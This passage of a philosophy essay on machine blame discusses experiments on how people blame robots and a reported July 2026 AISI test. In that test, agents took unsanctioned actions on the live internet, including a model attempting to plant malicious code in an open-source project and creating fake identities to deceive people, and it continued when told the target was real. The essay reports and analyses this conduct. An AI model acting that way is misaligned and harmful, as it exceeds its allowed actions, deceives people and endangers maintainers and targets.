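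Danaher is mainly concerned with what we owe to robots, not with whether we may blame them, but his method could also apply to blame. It would have to deal with machines that have learned to apologise from millions of human apologies. Danaher answers worries about faking by looking for consistency. If a friend limps into your office complaining about his leg and you see him sprinting the next day, you have reason to think he was pretending. Likewise, if an agent apologises for a false report and then files another an hour later, its behaviour is evidence that it was not remorseful.

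When we are unsure about a machine, caution gives us more reason to treat it as having moral status than to blame it. Behdadi and Munthe suggest that it is better to include some things that are not moral agents than to exclude some that are. We lose some convenience if we are needlessly kind to a robot, but if we wrongly blame one, we may stop looking for the person who should have prevented the harm.

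### How people blame machines

In *Do People Hold a Humanoid Robot Morally Accountable for the Harm It Causes?* (2012), Peter Kahn and colleagues had 40 students play a game with a robot called Robovie for a $20 prize. Robovie wrongly told each of them that they had not done well enough to win. In interviews afterwards, 65 per cent held it morally accountable to some degree. On average, they considered it less accountable than a person but more accountable than a vending machine.

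People may also hold robots to different standards. In *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (2015), Bertram Malle and colleagues ran two online experiments in which a total of 316 participants read about a human or a robot that could save several people by sacrificing one. Participants expected the sacrifice more from the robot than from the human, and blamed the robot more than the human for not making it. They blamed the human more for making the sacrifice than for doing nothing.

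Neither result shows that people resent robots in Strawson's sense, since someone can give a fictional robot a high blame score on a questionnaire without resenting it. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, by Yochanan Bigman and colleagues (2022), came closer to measuring a reactive attitude. Across eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring, participants felt less outrage when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, largely because they were less inclined to think that the algorithm had a prejudiced motive.

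That explanation supports Strawson, because people's outrage depended on the will they saw behind the act. In the same studies, participants were also less likely to hold the company responsible when it had used an algorithm. Owners may therefore benefit when people see nobody with a bad motive to blame, as well as when people blame the machine instead, as Véliz feared.

### The test of July 2026

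From 25 to 28 July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran AI agents on two computer-security challenges. The technical report quoted by Willison (2026) records 19 instances in 122 attempts in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models with open internet access and some safety filters off to learn what they can do.

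Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says its model Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions in the test. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that these included trying to get malicious code into an open-source software project and creating fake online identities to deceive people. The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no real-world harm. In October, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

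A person is dishonest, in the ordinary sense, when she tries to get someone else to believe what she thinks is false. An obvious excuse for the model would be that it thought it was playing a game. Anthropic had a good case for this excuse in some other incidents, because the testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access and then connected it by mistake. In this incident, the internet access was deliberate. Axios reports that the institute's researchers were not yet sure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action".

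The institute later replayed the scenario and reported in October 2026 that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when the researchers asked the model separately, it often described attacking as harmful.

For a functionalist, the model was literally dishonest if it had a state that represented the identities as false, aimed to make someone believe in them, and acted because of that state and that aim. The replay is the kind of experiment that functionalists need, but its result has two possible explanations. The model may have disbelieved what it was told and taken the warning as part of the test. Or it may have believed that the person was real and attacked anyway. If so, its judgement that the attack was harmful did not guide its conduct, as a principle would have to, and it could have been dishonest without being morally autonomous.

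It is less clear whether the agent would also be to blame. Semler discusses a similar uncertainty about psychopaths, who may be moral agents who behave badly or may not be moral agents at all. An agent that can say what is wrong with an attack but carries it out anyway could be either. To find out, we would have to learn whether moral considerations ever change what it does when they conflict with its task.

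On the biological view, the model had no aims of its own because nothing was at stake for it, so the identities were misleading but the model was not lying. A critic who thinks that a machine's meanings and goals come from its makers would say much the same. But being alive is not enough to make something dishonest. Some orchids attract male bees by looking and smelling like female bees, and nobody calls the orchids dishonest. The biological critic therefore has to explain what a liar has that an orchid lacks, and the explanation will probably involve beliefs and intentions, which functionalists think a machine could have.

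A cultural critic would start from the practice the agents exploited, in which people who run open-source projects often accept work from strangers and rely on names, records and recommendations. A person who invents a colleague to vouch for her betrays a trust she also depends on. The model had learned how such trust works from what people write about it, but nobody had relied on its word over the years or would shun it afterwards. On this view, it faked taking part in a practice it didn't belong to. For the critic, the charge of dishonesty would become literally true if the model took a lasting part in such a community, with a reputation to lose and promises others could hold it to.

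On Lassiter's proposal, we have to ask how people respond. Someone who discovered that a helpful stranger had been invented would probably feel resentment at once. On learning that the stranger was a model in a government test, he might instead resent the institute, which had given the model internet access with some safeguards off, or Anthropic, which had trained it. Anthropic's own phrase sounds like indignation, but the company responded by analysing the incident, as one does with something that needs fixing. If the man went on resenting the model itself, his resentment would be fitting only if the model had disregarded him. A person who knew the man was real, agreed that the attack would harm him and carried on would have disregarded him. Whether the model did so depends on whether it believed what the researchers told it.
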